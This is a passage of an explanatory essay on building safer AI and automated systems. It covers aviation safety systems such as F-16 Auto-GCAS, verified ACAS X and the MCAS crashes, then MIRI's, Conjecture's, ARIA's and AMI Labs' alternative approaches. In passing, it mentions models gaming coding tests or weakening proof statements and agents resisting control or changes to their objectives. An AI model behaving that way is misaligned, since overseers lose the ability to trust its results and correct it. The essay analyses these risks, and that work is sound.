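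The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. The system continuously calculates the path the aircraft would take in an immediate emergency climb and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. Just before it would be too late to avoid the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a dive. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

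Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance, and it works like the shield on the water tank. The program needs only the aircraft's position and speed, a terrain map, and a recovery manoeuvre that works, whatever the reason for the dive. The designers ranked their requirements, putting "do no harm" first, "do not impede" the pilot second, and avoiding the ground third. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them.

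A learned controller could take the pilot's place in such a design. In 2023, AI agents trained by reinforcement learning flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed one. The safety pilots on board never had to switch the agents off during the dogfights. The flights show that a neural controller can fly within limits set by people and other programs, but a few closely supervised flights can't establish a failure rate.

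Researchers have used proofs to check ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and it looks up this advice in a huge table that a computer calculated from a model of how aircraft move. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved in which situations each piece of advice would keep the aircraft apart, assuming that the pilot follows it promptly. They then checked the table against their theorem and found cases where the two conflicted, which the designers could examine before the system entered service.

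Researchers later compressed the table for a drone version, ACAS Xu, into 45 small neural networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several safety properties of these networks and found an input for which another property failed. Each network had 300 units, which made it small enough to verify. Unlike a network that processes camera images, it also took inputs with clear meanings, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, so an engineer could state exactly when it should advise a turn. These clear meanings mattered more here than whether the program was a table or a network.

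### MCAS

A readable rule with clearly defined inputs can still be deadly. Boeing added a program called MCAS to its 737 MAX to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. It used no machine learning. When the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the nose's angle to the oncoming air appeared too high, MCAS moved the tail surfaces to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for measuring this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

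On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor gave readings about 21 degrees too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down, the captain pulled it back up more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar sensor failure. The two accidents killed 346 people. An engineer could have proved beforehand that MCAS pushed the nose down whenever the measured angle was too high, and the proof would have been correct on both flights.

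The MCAS program was easy to understand for anyone who knew about it, but Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise a malfunction and respond correctly.

MCAS was a failure of human control as well as a dangerous error. Pilots could disable it with two switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail, and a Lion Air crew did this the day before the same aircraft crashed. The Ethiopian crew used the switches too, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

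Boeing's repair kept the basic rule. MCAS now compares both sensors and does nothing if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

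## What happened when people tried to build a safer alternative?

Waymo and Boeing built systems to drive and fly, and had to make them safe enough for those jobs. MIRI, the company Conjecture and the British research agency ARIA began with the dangers of advanced AI, and each looked for a different way to build or use it. Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is newer and much better funded than any of these projects, but he founded it mainly because he thinks language models will never become truly intelligent.

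### MIRI's new foundations

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. He worried that training selects a system for its behavior without determining its goals. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet many people use birth control. Training might similarly produce a capable AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. MIRI wanted methods that would apply as widely as gradient descent but be transparent from the start.

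Soares explicitly ruled out "GOFAI", or good old-fashioned AI, which includes expert systems. He did not promise that the new algorithms would compete with deep learning on speed or cost, and he wrote that they would not be sorting cat pictures from other pictures any time soon. The team built software to test its ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians.

Outsiders know little else about what the team built, because MIRI decided at the same time to keep most of its results private. Soares thought half-finished ideas would be little use to others. He also worried that a discovery about alignment might help somebody build a more powerful AI.

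Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Progress had also been too slow for the time he thought was left. MIRI had published some mathematical work, including a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, but it warned that its public research was not representative of all its work.

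Because the work is private, outsiders can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right. One small team's failure is weak evidence that no such foundations exist, but stronger evidence that finding them could take a long time. After about three years of work, people who had studied the problem for much longer had produced nothing they wanted to continue as their main project.

By December 2025, MIRI had shifted mainly to public communication and policy and was doing only "a small amount" of its own technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). It now campaigns for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Its 2026 updates cover AI governance and a new service for AI news and analysis.

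### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a company founded by the AI researcher Connor Leahy, proposed in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) to build AI that works out its answers the way people do. A chess program, for example, should play well for the same reasons as a good human player. Such systems would reproduce the steps of human thought without simulating the brain's neurons. Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone understanding how. Its engineers would use as little Magic as possible and record where they used it. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers have to label any code that the usual memory-safety guarantees don't cover.

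In the hospital robot, the network that recognises people would be labelled as Magic, while the decision to enter a room would follow steps that a hospital porter might give as reasons. Conjecture argued that developers who understood a system this well could keep its abilities within the human range, where existing laws and institutions work tolerably. It did not claim that the system would share human values or resist misuse, and it expected this route to general AI to be slower than the usual one.

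Readers on LessWrong found two serious difficulties. A keen amateur chess player wrote that he looks only a few moves ahead and relies mostly on an intuition about good moves that he can't put into words. A program that was good at chess for the same reasons would need a similar intuition, which would be Magic. He thought AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program built around a neural network, already played much as he did.

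The other difficulty is that software can run fast and in many copies. A thousand copies running at 1,000 times human speed would do a million hours of human thinking every hour. Limiting each copy to human ability would not keep the group within what human institutions can handle.

Conjecture withheld the technical details because other companies were racing to build powerful AI, so readers could not judge whether it had a workable method. One reader called the proposal a wish rather than a research agenda. Conjecture's later *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* describes a more modest version, in which developers train language models for specific tasks and use them sparingly in workflows built from separate components. This is easier to put into practice, but the limits now come from the narrow task and the surrounding software rather than from the system thinking like a person. Leahy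 ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA's programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, who led the paper on guaranteed safe AI, directed the programme when it began in 2024. He planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an energy grid, with mathematical guarantees of safety. He hoped this would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output.

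The plan was for one group of teams to build tools for writing mathematical models and proofs, another to train AI to use the tools, and a third to apply the results in industry. ARIA cancelled the training part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he had meant to pay for would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every team that applied. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for training to the tools.

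ARIA also moved away from the gatekeeper. It had started from the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and concluded in 2026 that events had proved this wrong. It dropped the next round of industrial applications and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, thinks the world is now less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time. She has redirected the programme towards helping society withstand the effects of AI.

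ARIA's tools are still being built, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. In 2025 Dalrymple wanted the first demonstration to be a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send their data over the public internet. An American military research programme had set a good precedent with verified software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. In 2026 ARIA invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

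ARIA's programme is still active and well funded, but its goal has changed. A verified firewall could stop an AI from breaking into a power grid, regardless of who built the AI or what it was trying to do. The firewall would not make the AI easier to correct or switch off.

### LeCun's billion dollars

LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs in Paris in December 2025. In March 2026 the company raised about $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Bezos Expeditions. MIRI spent about $7.7 million in 2020, the most it spent in any year from 2019 to 2024. AMI's first funding round would cover more than 130 years of spending at that rate.

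AMI works mainly on capability. It is building world models that learn from video and other sensor data, and it wants them to reason, remember and plan (Becher, 2026, *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*). It plans to start with healthcare, robotics, wearable devices and industrial automation, and to publish its research alongside commercial products. In July, LeCun told a conference in Paris that language models are useful but can't lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

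AMI also promises that its systems will be secure and easy to control. This promise rests on LeCun's older argument that people can write an agent's objectives and guardrails. Better world models would make an agent's predictions more accurate, but people would still have to decide how much each kind of harm should count.

Only tests of a complete agent could provide evidence for the safety claim. AMI could measure how often its planner breaks a guardrail in unfamiliar surroundings, and whether the agent lets people change its objective when the change would lower its score. Neither Becher nor Dina reports such a test. In early 2026 AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, expected to need about a year to produce anything usable in a product, so it is too early to judge the company on safety.

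### The bitter lesson

AMI's funding shows that investors will pay for an alternative to language models if they expect it to be more capable. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives a reason to doubt that hand-written knowledge will make AI more capable. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* summarises his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson". Sutton argued that researchers had repeatedly tried since the 1950s to build human insights into their programs, but that programs using large amounts of computing power for search and learning kept outperforming theirs. In 2025 he said the lesson still held, and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

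Critics reply that the best systems often contain symbols. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, combines a neural network with a search through a tree of possible moves. But this fits Sutton's lesson fairly well, because search is one of the two methods he recommends. The tree contains the exact rules of chess, but the program has to work out which moves are good.

A better counterexample is a system built by Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher. It uses a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic program to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She estimates that a network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. Her system needs about 70,000, and it reaches 92% with 7,000. Built-in structure therefore helps when data is scarce. Sutton would expect the advantage to shrink as data and computing power become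 cheaper, and we can't tell from Mao's figures whether it would.

Some of ARIA's experience supports Sutton. The agency had planned to train specialised AI for formal proofs, but general-purpose models improved so quickly that it dropped the plan before choosing the teams.

Sutton's argument is about capability, and a part that adds no capability may still be worth having for safety. The F-16's ground-avoidance system, for example, prevents crashes without making anyone a better fighter pilot. But if hand-made parts do make a system less capable, a company that uses them will fall behind its competitors and be tempted to remove them. The temptation should be strongest for hand-written knowledge inside the system's own reasoning, where it can limit what the system learns. A separate checker is easier to keep because engineers can replace the network it checks with a better one each year, although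 it still makes the system less useful when it blocks useful actions.

### Why safety researchers stay away

A LessWrong user asked in 2025 why people who worry about AI hardly consider neurosymbolic systems. The user was studying HOUDINI, which searches for short programs that combine neural networks, trains the networks, and saves them in a library for later tasks. People can read the program to see how the networks fit together, and the user hoped interpretability research could explain what happens inside each network.

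Another user, tailcalled, replied by linking to Wentworth's essay on why symbolic and probabilistic systems are no easier to interpret. A third participant considered this argument the only real reason for the neglect, because nobody knows of a neurosymbolic design that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. The same person still called the neglect a big mistake, and thought alignment researchers avoid the subject because it looks intimidating and because they prefer to work on what is already easy to study.

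These two opinions are compatible, because if few people have looked for a safer design, it is not surprising that nobody has found one. MIRI's failure makes the search look harder, but MIRI was one small team, and it was not trying to combine symbols with neural networks the way HOUDINI does. Shielded agents break fewer safety rules than unshielded ones in simulations, so the claim that no safer design exists is too strong for narrow tasks with a written list of dangers. That claim is much more plausible for a general-purpose agent that might resist control.

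The participants also disagreed about whether a safer design would be adopted if someone found one. One pointed out that no single person or body decides which kind of AI the world builds. By this participant's figures, 77% of venture capital was going to existing approaches to AI, with 26% going to OpenAI alone. The advocate of more research replied that a general architecture with strong safety guarantees would easily attract money and staff.

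The first participant agreed, but thought a new company would find it easier to get funding than to reach general AI before the large laboratories, which have a long head start. The company might do better to develop the design just far enough to show that it works, that it is safer and that switching to it would cause only a modest delay. It could then persuade a leading laboratory to adopt the design, perhaps by selling itself to that laboratory. The participant suspected that few start-ups try this because investors expect to earn less from an early sale.

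Time was also the main objection to Conjecture's plan. In 2023 a commenter with a background in neuroscience guessed that the project would take 10 to 15 years, while ordinary machine learning would become catastrophically dangerous in about five. The commenter thought that finishing in two or three years might take hundreds or thousands of people and up to billions of dollars, and that Conjecture had a handful of people and a few million dollars. These are one person's guesses, but they show why someone could like the design and still expect it to arrive too late. The commenter wanted governments to slow down other AI projects, which is close to what MIRI and Leahy now work on.

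### Could a safer design raise the risk?

In the LessWrong exchange, the advocate of more research also thought that start-ups working on alternative designs were only adding to the danger. A new design has to be capable before anyone will use it, and other developers can copy what makes it capable without copying what makes it safe. Scientist AI has this problem because a few lines of code would turn it into an agent. LeCun's planner has it too, because it would still run if someone deleted its guardrails.

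Suppose, for illustration, that today's systems have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that a new design has a 5% chance with its safeguards and a 20% chance without them. The new design lowers the average risk only if more than two-thirds of its users keep the safeguards. If half of them do, the average risk rises to 12.5%, even though the design halves the risk when people use it properly. A reputation for safety could add to the harm by leading people to use the design in more places, such as hospital wards where the old one would never have been allowed.

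Soares had considered this problem in 2018, using two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit to show how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and publishing it would not help anyone build a stronger AI. Probability theory can't classify pictures by itself, but it was central to developing the methods that do. Soares could not tell in advance which of the two a discovery about alignment would resemble, so he preferred to delay publication.

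He also thought there was less reason to worry if deep learning was already close to general AI, because new ideas from a small group would then have little time to affect anyone's capabilities. That condition looks much more likely now than it did in 2018. A project of MIRI's size would probably add little to the progress of laboratories that already spend billions. The worry is stronger for AMI, which has a billion dollars to develop the kind of planning agent that Byrnes considers more dangerous than a language model.

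ARIA intends to help the leading laboratories directly. It will release its tools as open source, and Dalrymple expects companies to use them to train their next models. He argues that a proof checker gives feedback that a model can't easily game, because a proof, unlike a set of tests, has to cover every case. This could discourage the cheating that ordinary coding tests reward, although a model could still weaken the statement it has to prove. The feedback would also make the models better at reasoning. Laboratories already train models with proof checkers such as Lean, so ARIA's tools probably add only a little to that ability, whereas a verified firewall would protect a power grid directly.

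Secrecy reduces the risk that other developers will copy a design, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the design is safe. MIRI and Conjecture both accepted this tradeoff, and outsiders still can't tell whether either had a promising idea. ARIA's approach partly avoids this dilemma, because a proof checker or a firewall doesn't choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Developers can publish one for others to attack and repair without publishing a new kind of agent.
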